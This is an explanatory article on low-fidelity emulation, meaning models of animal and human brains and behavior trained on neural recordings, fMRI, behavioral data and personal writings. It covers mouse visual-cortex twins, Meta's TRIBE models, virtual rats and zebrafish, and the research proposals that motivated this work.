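# Low-fidelity emulation: models of people built from brain recordings and behavioral data

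## What low-fidelity emulation is and where the idea came from

Low-fidelity emulation means training an AI model to imitate a person, or people in general, from recordings of brain activity or data on behavior and language, without copying the brain's wiring. Some models imitate animals instead, and much of the work on brain recordings uses mice. Neuroscientists want such models so they can run experiments on software instead of animals. Some AI safety researchers hope that a model close enough to a human would be safer than an AI built another way.

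The name plays on whole brain emulation, an older and much more demanding idea. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes it as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The scan has to yield a connectome, a complete diagram of which nerve cells connect to which. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) reports that scientists had finished connectomes for eleven animals by October 2025, nine of them worms and the other two fruit flies. A finished connectome does not guarantee a working emulation. Biologists have had one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 nerve cells, since 1986, and its digital versions still crawl badly. In low-fidelity emulation, researchers skip the connectome. They record what goes into a brain and what comes out, or some of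 the activity in between, and train a model to reproduce the recordings.

Schons distinguishes emulation, which recreates the internal architecture and lets it produce the behavior, from simulation, which only matches the behavior. By that standard, most low-fidelity emulation is simulation. Models of brain activity are harder to classify, because they have to match what happens inside the brain, though not the wiring that produces it.

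Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors, fall on the simulation side too. Schons calls them "widely successful brain simulation models". They already imitate human text very well, but they differ from low-fidelity emulations in what they learn from and how they are tested. An ordinary language model learns from text by millions of authors and is then trained further to be helpful, so it resembles nobody in particular. A low-fidelity emulation has a definite source (a set of brains, a group of participants, one person), and its makers score it on how closely it matches what that source did. The two overlap, because many low-fidelity emulations start out as ordinary language models. An online essay, *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems*, argues that the success of language models is a reason for optimism about "ems", or emulated people. If a network built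 very differently from a brain can pick up humanlike thinking from text, then a more brain-like network could learn from brain implants and reach human-level AI with human values sooner. That is a conjecture, but it shows why people who had given up on scanning brains became interested again.

### Learning by imitation

Nearly all of these models are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with a target and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. The methods differ mainly in the target they use.

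Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce recorded behavior or activity. If *x* is a situation and *y* is what the source did in it, training looks for the weights that give the recorded responses the highest probability, usually by minimizing the sum of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over all the recorded examples. This formula doesn't reward good results, so a network that learns chess by imitating a mediocre player's games learns the player's blunders too. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, rewards the network for winning, whether or not any human would have played that way.

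Distillation is a closely related method in which a student network learns to copy the outputs of another, usually larger, model called the teacher. The student copies the teacher's whole pattern of responses, including the probabilities it assigns to the answers it doesn't choose. Some researchers treat the brain as the teacher. While the label on a photograph might give only the word "cat", a recording of someone looking at the photograph gives thousands of numbers, some of which may reflect what else the cat resembles.

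Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a large and broad dataset such as much of the internet. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that starts from the pretrained weights and uses narrower data. Low-fidelity emulation depends heavily on fine-tuning because no one person or brain supplies enough data to train a large network from scratch.

### Three sources of data

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells. They signal to one another mainly through spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. An ideal brain recording would capture every spike from every neuron. No existing method does this for any animal, and the four common methods fall short in different ways.

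Surgeons implant electrodes, which are thin conductors, in the brain to record voltage changes from nearby cells. Electrodes can record individual spikes for long periods, but only from neurons close to the implant, a few thousand at most, and implanting them always damages some tissue. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes and records roughly 300 to 1,200 neurons. Calcium imaging can record many more. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons light up when they fire, then film the light through a microscope. One project recorded about 75,000 mouse neurons for around two hours, and newer microscopes have recorded a million. But the film runs at only 1 to 30 frames a second, so spikes in quick succession blur together. Ethical and technical limits also prevent researchers from making this genetic change in human brains.

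Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery and covers the whole human brain. It measures blood oxygen, which tracks neural activity, in blocks of about one cubic millimeter. Each measurement averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds. Schons compares the loss to shrinking a 4K phone video to a single pixel. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp. Its timing is accurate to the millisecond, but each signal sums the activity of millions of neurons. Most human data are therefore coarse, and detailed recordings come mostly from animals.

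The simplest model in this family predicts brain activity from what the subject saw or heard. For example, experimenters show a mouse a film, record part of its visual cortex, and train a network to output each neuron's response to each moment of the film. A more ambitious model predicts the next moment of activity and movement from the moments before, so it can keep running on its own output. In brain-tuning, researchers further train an existing AI model until its internal activity predicts human brain recordings. A model trained on data from one animal resembles the recorded patch of that animal's brain, while one trained on data from many subjects resembles what their brains have in common.

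Some low-fidelity emulations model the choices of many people, using data from decades of psychology experiments in which participants choose between gambles, learn which button pays, or decide whether to trust a stranger. The model receives a description of the task and a participant's earlier choices, and learns to predict the next one. In a sense, it resembles an average person. Suppose 60 of 100 participants take a guaranteed $50 and 40 gamble on $110. Without further information about them, the model's best prediction is a 60 percent chance that a participant takes the $50. That is correct for the group, but it describes none of the participants if each would make the same choice every time.

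A language-model twin is meant to resemble a particular person. Its maker gives a language model a record of that person's interviews, survey answers, emails and published writings, either as text to read before answering or as data for fine-tuning. The model then has to predict how the person would respond to a new question. It uses no brain data. Schons expects that more data about someone's writing, speech or behavior will bring a closer match in word choice, preferences and opinions. That is easy to believe for word choice. A match in opinions is harder to establish because a model can sound exactly like someone and still get their views wrong, so the only real check is to ask the person.

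### Origins

The idea of rebuilding a person from records is older than the methods that now attempt it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described "reconstructive uploading" as one way people alive today might live on in a far more advanced future. A superintelligence would use whatever remained of someone, such as brain scans, medical data, genetic material, audio and video, writings, and the testimony of acquaintances, to reverse-engineer a system with nearly the same functional organization as the original mind. Chalmers thought that even limited records might narrow the possibilities considerably, because the structure of a human being already rules many out. Language-model twins rely on a similar shortcut. The pretrained model supplies a general picture of how people talk and think, so the interviews only have to narrow it down to one person.

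Chalmers worried about whether the reconstruction would be the same person. An upload of someone with a twin would in effect also be an upload of the twin, who is plainly a different person. A defender can reply that the records came from only one twin, but Chalmers found it hard to see how choosing between two identical scans could produce two different people, and he left the question open. Low-fidelity emulation can mostly leave it open too, because a model can predict someone's answers without being that person.

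The machine-learning side of the idea comes from Gwern Branwen's essay *WBE and DRL* (2018), whose title abbreviates whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning. Gwern credits a pseudonymous Reddit commentator, starspawn0, who had posted about it a year earlier. *WBE and DRL* describes many ways to use brain data to help train ordinary deep neural networks. Gwern placed these between the two approaches that discussions of artificial minds had assumed: training a network from scratch and scanning a brain more or less neuron by neuron. For example, training a network to predict where people look while driving could teach it which parts of a scene matter, which it would otherwise have to learn on its own. Brain responses could also replace labels that people find hard to give, such as moral judgments or feelings of safety and fairness.

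The essay's most detailed proposal borrows from MAML, a technique for finding starting weights that adapt quickly to new cases. Researchers would show a set of images to a group of people and record their brains. They would then adjust a seed network slightly so that its activations come closer to one person's recordings, and repeat the step across the group. With enough people, the network should adapt quickly to anyone new. The essay is not entirely consistent about what the network should resemble. Its opening summary describes imitating "an average brain", but in this passage the target is the generic algorithm that each brain carries out somewhat differently, which averaging brains would not necessarily reveal.

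Gwern thought these methods were not necessarily the best at any task, and suspected that a simpler approach with far more data would usually beat them. Gwern's case for pursuing them was long-term. Brain imaging was improving steadily, and a network that imitates a brain avoids the labor of scanning one, so it might reach general intelligence well before whole brain emulation.

The label "lo-fi" goes back at least to May 2023, when the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage technology, gathered about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, including Gwern. The institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a project from the meeting called Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads. The team would film and record a mouse throughout its life, use the recordings to infer an artificial network that behaves like it, and compare how the model of a two-year-old mouse and the real mouse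 react to new tasks. They estimated the cost at around $10 million. The plan was less low-fidelity than its name suggested, because it still included a connectome scan to verify the result. It was not among the three projects that won development money in the participants' vote.

A year later, a workshop in Berkeley had a separate track for "lo-fi" emulation. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, defines the term broadly, to include "partial data or brain samples, animal models, and/or advanced technology". The lo-fi sessions even included a talk on scaling up electron microscopy to map whole mouse brains, which under a strict definition is high-fidelity work. Foresight's grant program describes the approach more narrowly, as combining behavior data, neural recordings and deep learning into "a good-enough model of the brain". One speaker, the neuroscientist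 Catalin Mitelut, was already planning to build a neural emulator from rodent recordings. In a talk abstract, *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, Mitelut presents the approach as possibly a shorter-term goal than recording every neuron in an animal. Rao reports differing timelines for a human lo-fi emulation: seven years, at $1 billion to $2 billion, in a comparison table, and up to 20 years in the working group's own summary.

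Another Berkeley speaker, Patrick Mineault, was the lead author of a long roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024). It collected ideas that had previously circulated mostly in white papers, blog posts and short talks, and sorted them into eight proposals. The right-hand column applies the definition of low-fidelity emulation to each.

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Low-fidelity emulation? |
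|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Train models that predict sensory neurons, work out what makes them robust, and build that into AI | Yes |
| Build embodied digital twins | Train models on brain activity and behavior, and run them in virtual bodies | Yes |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate brains from connectomes and neural activity | No, this is the whole brain emulation route |
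| Develop better cognitive architectures | Scale up existing Bayesian models of human thinking | No |
| Use brain data to fine-tune AI | Train existing AI systems further on brain recordings | Yes |
| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Put AI through a training sequence modeled on evolution | No |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out what brains learn to minimize or seek | Partly: it uses similar data, but to extract goals |
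| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Study the insides of AI systems with neuroscientists' tools | No |

All three clear cases start from brain recordings, and the list has no entry for copying a particular person from interviews or writings.

Mineault and colleagues want to copy only the useful properties of humans, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, because people also wage war and favor their own groups, and a naive replica of the brain would do the same. This is only possible if the model captures those useful properties. A perfect whole brain emulation would reproduce everything, while an imitation reproduces only what affected its training data. The network also fills in some properties by itself, and these can be hard to tell apart from the copied ones from outside. For instance, the only trace of someone's honesty under pressure in an interview may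 be a remark about honesty. For each of these methods, then, the question is which properties of the source survive the approximation. They might include how it sees and chooses, what it thinks, or even, as the value inheritance argument requires, what it cares about.

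## Models that predict the activity of recorded neurons

A sensory digital twin is a model that predicts how recorded neurons respond to any image, film or sound, including ones the animal never saw or heard. Most model vision in mice or macaques. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a large twin of the mouse visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes what the animal sees.

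### From a film frame to a firing rate

The network has four parts. The first works out what the film looks like from the mouse's eye. The mouse's head is fixed in front of a monitor, but its eyes still move, so the same frame can land on different parts of the retina. The network estimates the eye's rotation from the pupil's position and traces light rays between the retina and the screen. The second part takes in the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which indicate how alert it is.

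The third part is the core, which all the neurons share. It turns the corrected film and the behavior signals into 512 features, each of which measures how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the view. One feature might respond to edges moving left, though the patterns are learned in training and have no labels. The fourth part is the readout, a small set of numbers fitted to each neuron: two coordinates for the spot in the visual field that the neuron responds to, one weight for each feature, and a constant called the bias. Most of the model's accuracy comes from the core and readout, since removing the eye correction or the behavior signals lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3 percent.

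If *h* is the list of feature values at the neuron's spot, *w* its weights and *b* its bias, the predicted activity is

*r* = exp(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The network multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and the bias, and takes the exponential, which keeps the prediction above zero. Training then compares *r* with the recorded activity *y* and tries to minimize the sum of

*r* − *y* log *r*

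over all neurons and moments. This formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. If a neuron fires *r* spikes on average, the probability of seeing exactly *y* is *r*^*y* *e*^(−*r*) / *y*!. The negative logarithm of that is *r* − *y* log *r*, plus a term the model can't affect. So the Poisson loss is ordinary imitation learning applied to spikes. It beat the more familiar squared error by 9.6 percent in Wang and colleagues' tests.

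Suppose the core had three features instead of 512, with values 1, 0.5 and 2 at some moment, and a neuron had weights 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3 and a bias of −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2, and adding the bias gives 0.7, so the predicted spike count is exp(0.7), or about 2.01. If the neuron fired three spikes, the loss is 2.01 − 3 × 0.7 = −0.09. A prediction of 3 would give −0.30, the lowest possible value, and a prediction of 6 would give 0.62.

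Training changes each weight in proportion to its feature multiplied by the error, which is 3 − 2.01 = 0.99. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become roughly 0.85, −0.38 and 0.40, the bias becomes −0.45, and the prediction rises to 2.74. The same error also adjusts the core, along with the errors of every other neuron, so the core ends up representing what the neurons have in common. (The example simplifies one thing. The team used calcium imaging, so *y* was an estimate of spiking from fluorescent light and not a count.)

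### Separating error from noise

A neuron's response to the same clip varies from one showing to the next. A model whose only input is the clip can't predict this variation, so it would be unfair to count it as error. Explainable variance explained is the share of the repeatable variance in a neuron's responses that a model predicts. If the responses have a variance of 10, of which 4 is repeatable, a model that accounts for 3 explains 30 percent of the total variance but 75 percent of the explainable variance.

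Wang and colleagues use a related score, normalized correlation. They average the model's and the neuron's responses over repeated showings, correlate the two averages, and divide by the highest correlation expected from a perfect model given the neuron's noise. Squaring this score gives a rough equivalent of explainable variance explained, so a normalized correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42 percent.

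Both measures count any activity that doesn't repeat as noise. Some of it is random, but some may come from the animal's attention or from other parts of its brain. A high score therefore shows that a model predicts the part of the response that the film drives, which could be a small part of the neuron's activity.

### One core for many mice

To train the core, the team recorded more than 900 minutes of activity from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. The mice watched clips from action films such as *Mad Max* because mouse vision is blurry and responds mainly to movement, as Bai (2025) explains in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*. The team then froze the core and fitted only the other three parts to four new mice. For comparison, they trained complete networks from scratch on each new mouse.

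The shared core greatly reduced the amount of data needed from a new mouse. Mineault and colleagues summarize the result with a test on moving striped patches, in which models with the shared core needed 16 minutes of recording to reach a normalized correlation of 0.55, while models trained from scratch needed 76. The saving was smaller on ordinary film, where models with the shared core passed 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of data and those trained from scratch needed more than an hour.

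The striped patches also tested how the model handles out-of-distribution stimuli, meaning stimuli unlike anything in its training data. None of the models had trained on them, or on the still photographs, flashing dots, drifting noise patterns and clouds of moving dots that the mice also saw. The shared core improved predictions for all of these. The team also compared individual neurons with their simulated versions. Many visual neurons prefer edges at a particular angle, and for the 11 percent with the strongest preference in the model, the real and simulated angles typically differed by 4 degrees. This is good evidence that the model learned something general about how the mouse visual cortex responds, and didn't just memorize its responses to action films. However, the new stimuli were shown on the same monitor, to mice that were still sitting or walking with their heads fixed.

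A neuron's anatomy can be partly predicted from the weights a model learns for it. In the MICrONS project, scientists recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse and then mapped a cubic millimeter of its visual cortex with electron microscopes. Wang and colleagues fitted a readout to each recorded neuron and tried to predict its anatomy from the 512 feature weights alone. They identified which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68 percent accuracy (chance is 25 percent), and which of eleven cell types it was with 32 percent accuracy (chance is 9 percent).

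The weights also helped predict which neurons connect to each other, beyond what the closeness of their branches could explain. Neurons connect more readily if they respond to the same kind of stimulus than if they respond to the same part of the visual field. The model could separate these two factors because its readout stores a neuron's location separately from its feature weights. So a model trained without any wiring data still picks up a little information about the wiring. But it got the cell type wrong about two times in three, and nobody could reconstruct a connectome from that information.

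### Predicting the next moment

A real visual cortex stays active in the dark, when there is no film to explain what it does. Autoregressive models predict activity from earlier activity. The simplest kind is linear:

*y*ₜ = *b* + *A*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *A*_C *y*ₜ₋_C + *Bx*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ lists the activity of every recorded neuron at time *t*, *x*ₜ describes the stimulus, and *C* is the number of past steps the model uses. The table *A*₁ contains the weights for predicting each neuron's current activity from every neuron's activity one step earlier. In a rollout, the model continues from its own predictions. Most recent models replace the tables with a transformer, the type of network that language models use.

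Combining recordings is harder here than in a sensory digital twin, because the neurons' activity is the input as well as the output. A probe might pick up 300 neurons in one mouse and 500 in another, and neuron 17 in the first has no counterpart in the second. One solution is to give each recording its own input layer, which combines its neurons' activity into a fixed-length list of numbers, and its own output layer, which converts the result back into activity for those neurons.

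Another solution is to cut each neuron's activity into short chunks, which the model treats like words, and add learned numbers that identify the neuron, the session and the animal. The model then condenses all the chunks, however many there are, into a fixed number of summaries. To predict a neuron's activity, it uses that neuron's identifying numbers to look up the relevant information in the summaries. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used this method for the mouse visual cortex. Its best forecasts of the next second had a correlation of 0.25 with the real activity, or 0.34 if the model was also given the film. These are raw correlations on single showings, so they aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' scores, which were adjusted for noise.

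*BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such models transfer between animals. Its recordings cover 139 mice and 276 brain regions and total more than 800,000 neuron-hours (a neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for one hour). During the recordings, a striped patch appeared on one side of a screen, and the mice turned a wheel to move it to the center for a drop of water. Models could pretrain on data from 126 of the mice and were tested on the other 13.

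In one test, models had to predict the activity of hidden neurons from the activity of the rest. In another, they had to predict the next 200 milliseconds of activity. A model scores 0 if it always predicts a neuron's average rate and 1 if it matches the recording exactly. The best models scored 0.19 on hidden neurons and 0.18 on forecasting. Even a perfect model would score below 1 because spiking is partly random, but both scores are still modest, especially since the forecasts covered only a fifth of a second.

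Pretraining on other mice helped slightly. The best score for a model trained on a single session was 0.18 for hidden neurons and 0.16 for forecasting. Pretraining raised the best accuracy from 64 to 69 percent for decoding which way a mouse chose to turn the wheel. No model was best at every task, and the one that best predicted hidden neurons scored lower on forecasting than two single-session models. Models designed to recognize types of neurons could often identify the brain region a neuron came from, while those trained to predict activity or behavior did this poorly.

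The models that predict activity and behavior also need calibration data from each new animal, since they have to learn its neurons' identifying numbers or its input layer. This calibration may not last even one session. Andre and colleagues first tried fitting models to the start of each session and testing them on the end, but forecasting was so hard that they could barely tell the models apart. They suspect that the recordings drift over an hour or more, so that the signal labeled "neuron 17" no longer reliably comes from the same cell. They switched to fitting and testing on alternating five-minute blocks, so the reported scores come from easier conditions than real use would involve.

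### Human versions

Researchers rarely have electrodes in human brains, so the largest human models use fMRI. The best known are Meta's TRIBE models. The first, introduced in *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), won a contest among 263 teams to predict people's brain responses to films. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its successor, TRIBE v2, was trained and tested on 1,118 hours of scans from 720 people. Most of those people's scans were used only for testing. The training data consisted of 452 hours of scans from 25 people.

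Like the mouse model, TRIBE v2 has a core and readouts, but much of its core consists of three existing AI models with fixed weights, which turn the video, soundtrack and words into features. A transformer combines the features over 100 seconds, and a separate layer for each person converts the result into activity at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface and 9,000 below it. Only the transformer and the layers around it are trained on brain data. When TRIBE v2 correctly predicts where the brain responds to a face, its ability to recognize the face probably comes from the AI video model, and it learned the location of the response from the scans. TRIBE v2 is therefore weaker evidence than the mouse model that a model can learn a way of seeing from brain data.

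During training, the model sometimes uses a shared layer instead of the person-specific ones, which lets it predict the average response of people who weren't in its training data. On the cleanest dataset, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group average, about twice that of a typical participant's own scan. This comparison favors the model, because a single scan contains a lot of noise and the model's output doesn't. After fine-tuning on up to an hour of one person's scans, the model predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a linear model fitted to that person alone. It is still better at predicting an average viewer than any particular one, though Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls it "a digital twin of human neural activity".

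The team also repeated some classic experiments on the model. They showed it faces, places, bodies and written characters, and the predicted activity rose in the regions known to respond to each. Other tests have found limits. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) compared TRIBE v2 with an earlier study of people looking at charts, and found agreement mainly in regions that handle perception. Some of the smallest differences between conditions were in the frontal regions that the original study had examined. Silent still images are unlike the video the model was trained on, which may be part of the reason. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) found that stronger predicted activity across the whole cortex did not mark the parts of videos that people watch again. Overall strength is a crude measure, but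 the result is a reason not to treat predicted brain activity as a record of what people like.

The TRIBE models predict each response from the film alone, and they process a whole stretch of film at once, so a prediction for one moment can draw on scenes the viewer hasn't reached. In *NeuroWorld*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that brains don't work this way. Their model compresses each scan into a brain state, predicts the next state from earlier states and the film so far, and then uses its own predictions to predict later states. They tested it on 30 people in three datasets and report that it produced better sequences of predictions than earlier methods.

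A later paper, *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on how much the added complexity helps. It tested eight models, including versions of TRIBE v2 and NeuroWorld, on people who weren't in the training data. Among the models that received the last eight scans of the person's brain, the linear formula above generally beat the neural networks. Complex networks had an advantage only when predicting from the film alone, and then only on some datasets. Zhao and colleagues retrained the published networks from scratch and rebuilt NeuroWorld from its description, so the originals might do better.

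They also partly explain why forecasting from recent scans works so well. In a simulation, they kept the neural activity the same and changed only how quickly blood flow responded to it. A slower response generally kept the forecasts accurate for longer. An fMRI model can therefore forecast well mostly because blood oxygen changes slowly, even if it has learned little about how neural activity changes.

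### What the models leave out

None of these models learns from new input after training. A mouse that watches the same clip every day will get used to it, but its digital twin will respond the same way on the hundredth day as on the first. Mineault and colleagues describe such twins as static snapshots stitched together from several animals. They expect models that include learning to need more data, but say the amount is hard to forecast.

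These models also have almost no memory. Wang and colleagues trained their network on samples lasting 2.3 seconds, and TRIBE v2 processes 100 seconds of input at a time. If an actor reminds a viewer of an old friend, the viewer's brain may respond strongly, but the model's input contains nothing about the friend.

Unrecorded areas are a larger gap. The mouse twin covers one class of neuron in the visual areas of one hemisphere. Signals those areas receive from the rest of the brain, such as those about hunger or fear, can reach the model only through their effects on running and the pupils. fMRI covers the whole brain, but coarsely. Zhao and colleagues found that recent scans improved predictions most in regions where people's responses to the same film differed. That fits the idea that much of what a film-only model misses in those regions is the person's own ongoing activity, not noise.

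A model can predict activity without capturing its causes. Suppose an unrecorded neuron drives two recorded ones, A and B, with A firing slightly earlier. An autoregressive model will learn to predict B from A. If an experimenter then silenced A, the model would predict that B goes quiet, but B would keep firing. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) similarly notes that TRIBE v2 doesn't directly explain how receptors, the balance of excitation and inhibition, or anatomical connections produce the activity it predicts. For that reason, it would be a poor guide to the effects of a drug or an injury, however well it predicted brain activity in healthy people watching television.

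Wang et al. and d'Ascoli et al. both acknowledge that their models describe passive viewing. The actions of the mice and the people did not affect what came next on the screen, so the data contain very little information about what either would try to achieve.

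## From predicted brain activity to an artificial animal that behaves

When a mouse turns its head, its view changes. A sensory digital twin can't move, and the next frame of its film is the same whatever activity it predicts. To behave like an animal, a model has to convert its activity into movement, which changes what it senses and therefore its later activity. Errors feed back in the same way. If the model turns slightly too far, its next prediction is based on a view the real mouse never had.

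An embodied digital twin is a model of brain activity and behavior together, run in a simulated body and environment. Mineault and colleagues take their standard for success from the whole brain emulation literature. Given *x*(*T*₀), the state of the brain and body at some starting time, the simulation should predict *x*(*t*) at every later time to within a small error ε. The state can include firing rates, the position and speed of the limbs, the load on each muscle, and the connectome, which reflects the animal's accumulated memories.

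The twin's makers have no connectome, so they have to infer the state from recordings. It helps to give the model several past moments instead of one, just as it takes two photographs of a pendulum to show which way it is swinging. The twin still can't include a memory that had no effect on the animal's activity or behavior during the recordings.

### Building the twin

Mineault and colleagues would start by pretraining an autoregressive model on recordings of brain activity and behavior. In worms and larval zebrafish, scientists can record a large share of the neurons at once. In mice and larger animals, the model would have to combine many partial recordings.

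The next step is to attach a body. Researchers build virtual skeletons, joints and muscles from dissections and scans, then load them into a physics simulator, often MuJoCo, which calculates how the body moves under gravity and other forces. Such bodies exist for worms, fruit flies, larval zebrafish, mice, rats, macaques and humans. Software can also work out a real animal's posture from video, so researchers can put the virtual animal in the same pose.

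The virtual body then needs senses. Vision is the easiest, because a virtual camera can sit where the eyes would be, and a sensory digital twin could serve as a more detailed eye. Smell is much harder. Touch is also much harder in rats and mice, because they rely heavily on their whiskers and the forces on a whisker are hard to measure while the animal runs around.

The last step is further training inside the simulation. Recordings never cover every situation, and the virtual world never quite matches the real one, so a model trained only on recordings will fail at some things. Researchers can correct this with more imitation learning or with reinforcement learning. Mineault and colleagues compare this to how companies turn a pretrained language model into a chatbot. But if researchers reward a virtual rat for crossing a gap, the way it crosses may depend more on that reward than on the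 recordings.

### Mitelut's theory and Netholabs

How detailed do the recordings need to be? Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, argues that no particular level of detail is necessary in principle. The theory divides the brain into parcels, which could be single neurons or large blocks of tissue. If *w*ₜ is the activity of all the parcels at time *t* and *s*ₜ is the stimulus, an emulator consists of two learned functions:

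*w*ₜ = *R*(*w*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ₋₁)

behavior at time *t* = *E*(*w*ₜ)

*R* predicts how the activity develops and *E* converts it into behavior. Both can be ordinary neural networks, and nobody has to understand how the brain does either job. Mitelut expects accuracy to improve with more data and smaller parcels. Current fMRI data probably wouldn't be enough for a perfect emulator, but the theory doesn't rule out a good one trained on a very large amount of fMRI data.

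Mitelut estimates the size of GPT-4's training set and calculates that a fairly modest laboratory could collect as much data. Recording 128 brain parcels in each of 15 rodents, 1,000 times a second for two years, would produce 15 × 128 × 1,000 × 63 million, or about 121 trillion, readings. The comparison counts each reading as equal to one token, the word or word fragment that a language model processes. This overstates how much information the recordings contain, because a voltage reading usually differs very little from the one a millisecond earlier, so most of the readings add almost nothing. The recordings are also coarse. A mouse brain has around 70 million neurons, so if 128 parcels covered all of it, each would contain an average of more than 500,000.

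The theory claims that a sufficiently accurate emulator would share its source's conscious experiences as well as its behavior. Mitelut proposes training another network to predict reports of conscious states. It's hard to see how this could test the claim, since a network trained to produce such reports would do so whether or not it experienced anything.

The practical work began with animal behavior. In the abstract of a talk on lo-fi emulation, Mitelut mentions preliminary findings from a multi-year project at New York University to record naturally behaving rodents for weeks at a time. Rao lists Mitelut's work among the projects funded by Foresight grants, under a title about developing "a Turing Test for Cloning of Biological Organisms".

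Mitelut has since founded Netholabs, a British startup. Its home page describes recording "rich, high-resolution neurobehavioural data from living systems" and using it to train what the company calls the world's largest neural foundation models. Netholabs promises more efficient AI, more capable robots and "personalized intelligence". Its profile on PL Network, an online directory, gives the ultimate goal as scaling laws (rules for how accuracy grows with data) for whole brain emulation and mind uploading in humans. Mitelut's own PL Network profile lists the first rodent digital twins among the company's aims. None of these pages gives the size of a dataset, the design of a trained model or an accuracy score, so they are evidence only of what Netholabs intends to do.

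The recording part of the plan is realistic. *Towards foundation models of naturalistic collective social-neural dynamics* (2025) describes 17 groups of three or four mice that lived together in an enriched enclosure for a week while cameras filmed them continuously and wireless devices recorded their brain activity. Collecting such data does not establish that a model trained on it would behave like a mouse.

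### Virtual rats, flies and fish

The best-known virtual animal so far is a rat that Diego Aldarondo, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues at Harvard built with Google DeepMind. They recorded the movements of real rats in high resolution and trained a network to reproduce them with a virtual body in MuJoCo (Harvard Gazette, *Want to make robots more agile?*, 2024).

Cameras recorded how a rat's legs moved but not the forces that moved them, so the network had no recorded forces to copy and had to find them by trial and error. The network received the movement to reproduce and produced a set of forces, and the simulator calculated how the virtual body would move. The reward was higher the more closely that body followed the real rat's movement. This is reinforcement learning, but the reward depended only on resemblance, so the network was still learning to imitate.

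The trained network could also imitate movements that weren't in its training data. More surprisingly, its internal activity predicted the activity of neurons in real rats making the same movements. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, adds that the recordings came from the motor cortex and the dorsal striatum, two areas that help control movement, and that the network fitted them better than the alternative models. The network had learned only from movement, and it apparently came to resemble the brain because it had to solve the same problem with a similar body. A realistic body may therefore provide some of the benefit that Mineault and colleagues expect from brain data.

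The virtual rat computes how to follow a path it is given, but it doesn't choose the path. Ölveczky suggested that a next step might be to let it solve tasks on its own.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, made the method need much less computation and applied it to a fruit fly, a stick insect, a worm and a mouse's arm as well as a rat. Training takes 6 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor. The virtual rat also needed surprisingly little data. The team trained it on five-second clips of movement, and most of the improvement came within the first 50 clips, or about four minutes. The virtual rat's body typically stayed within about 10 millimeters of its target, less than 5 percent of a rat's length.

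The researchers then gave the rat the task of escaping from a bowl-shaped landscape. They replaced the part of the network that reads the recorded path with a new network trained for this task, and kept the part that turns intentions into movements. The rat now chose its own path towards a goal the researchers had set, and its earlier training made its movements more natural.

*Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (2025) describes another simulated fly, with one network for walking and another for flight, both trained to match filmed flies. Each network receives commands for how the body should shift and turn, and produces the movements to carry them out. A real fly's nerve cord does a similar job, but the networks aren't intended as exact models of it.

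None of these animals learned from brain activity and behavior together, as an embodied digital twin should. Mineault and colleagues mention a proposed design of that kind for the worm *C. elegans*, in which a transformer would predict neural activity and behavior from past observations.

A virtual zebrafish comes closer to having a goal of its own. It imitates an odd behavior studied in the laboratory. A larval zebrafish with its head held still watches moving stripes that make it seem to drift backward. It tries to swim against the drift, but its swimming has no effect on the stripes. After a while it gives up, rests, and later tries again. Earlier experiments had traced the giving up to neurons that signal each failed attempt and to astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, which add up the failures until they trigger other neurons that stop the swimming.

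Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, built a simulated fish with five joints and a camera for eyes. They first let it swim freely, so that it learned a model of how swimming normally changes what it sees. They froze this model and put the fish in the stripe experiment, where it began learning a second one. If εₜ is the disagreement between the two models' predictions and ε̂ₜ is a running average of it, the fish's reward at each moment is

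|ε̂ₜ − εₜ|

minus a penalty for effort. When the fish swims, the frozen model predicts that the view will change, the new one predicts that it won't, and the disagreement is large. When the fish rests, the two mostly agree. Since the reward is for departing from the recent average in either direction, neither constant swimming nor constant rest pays for long.

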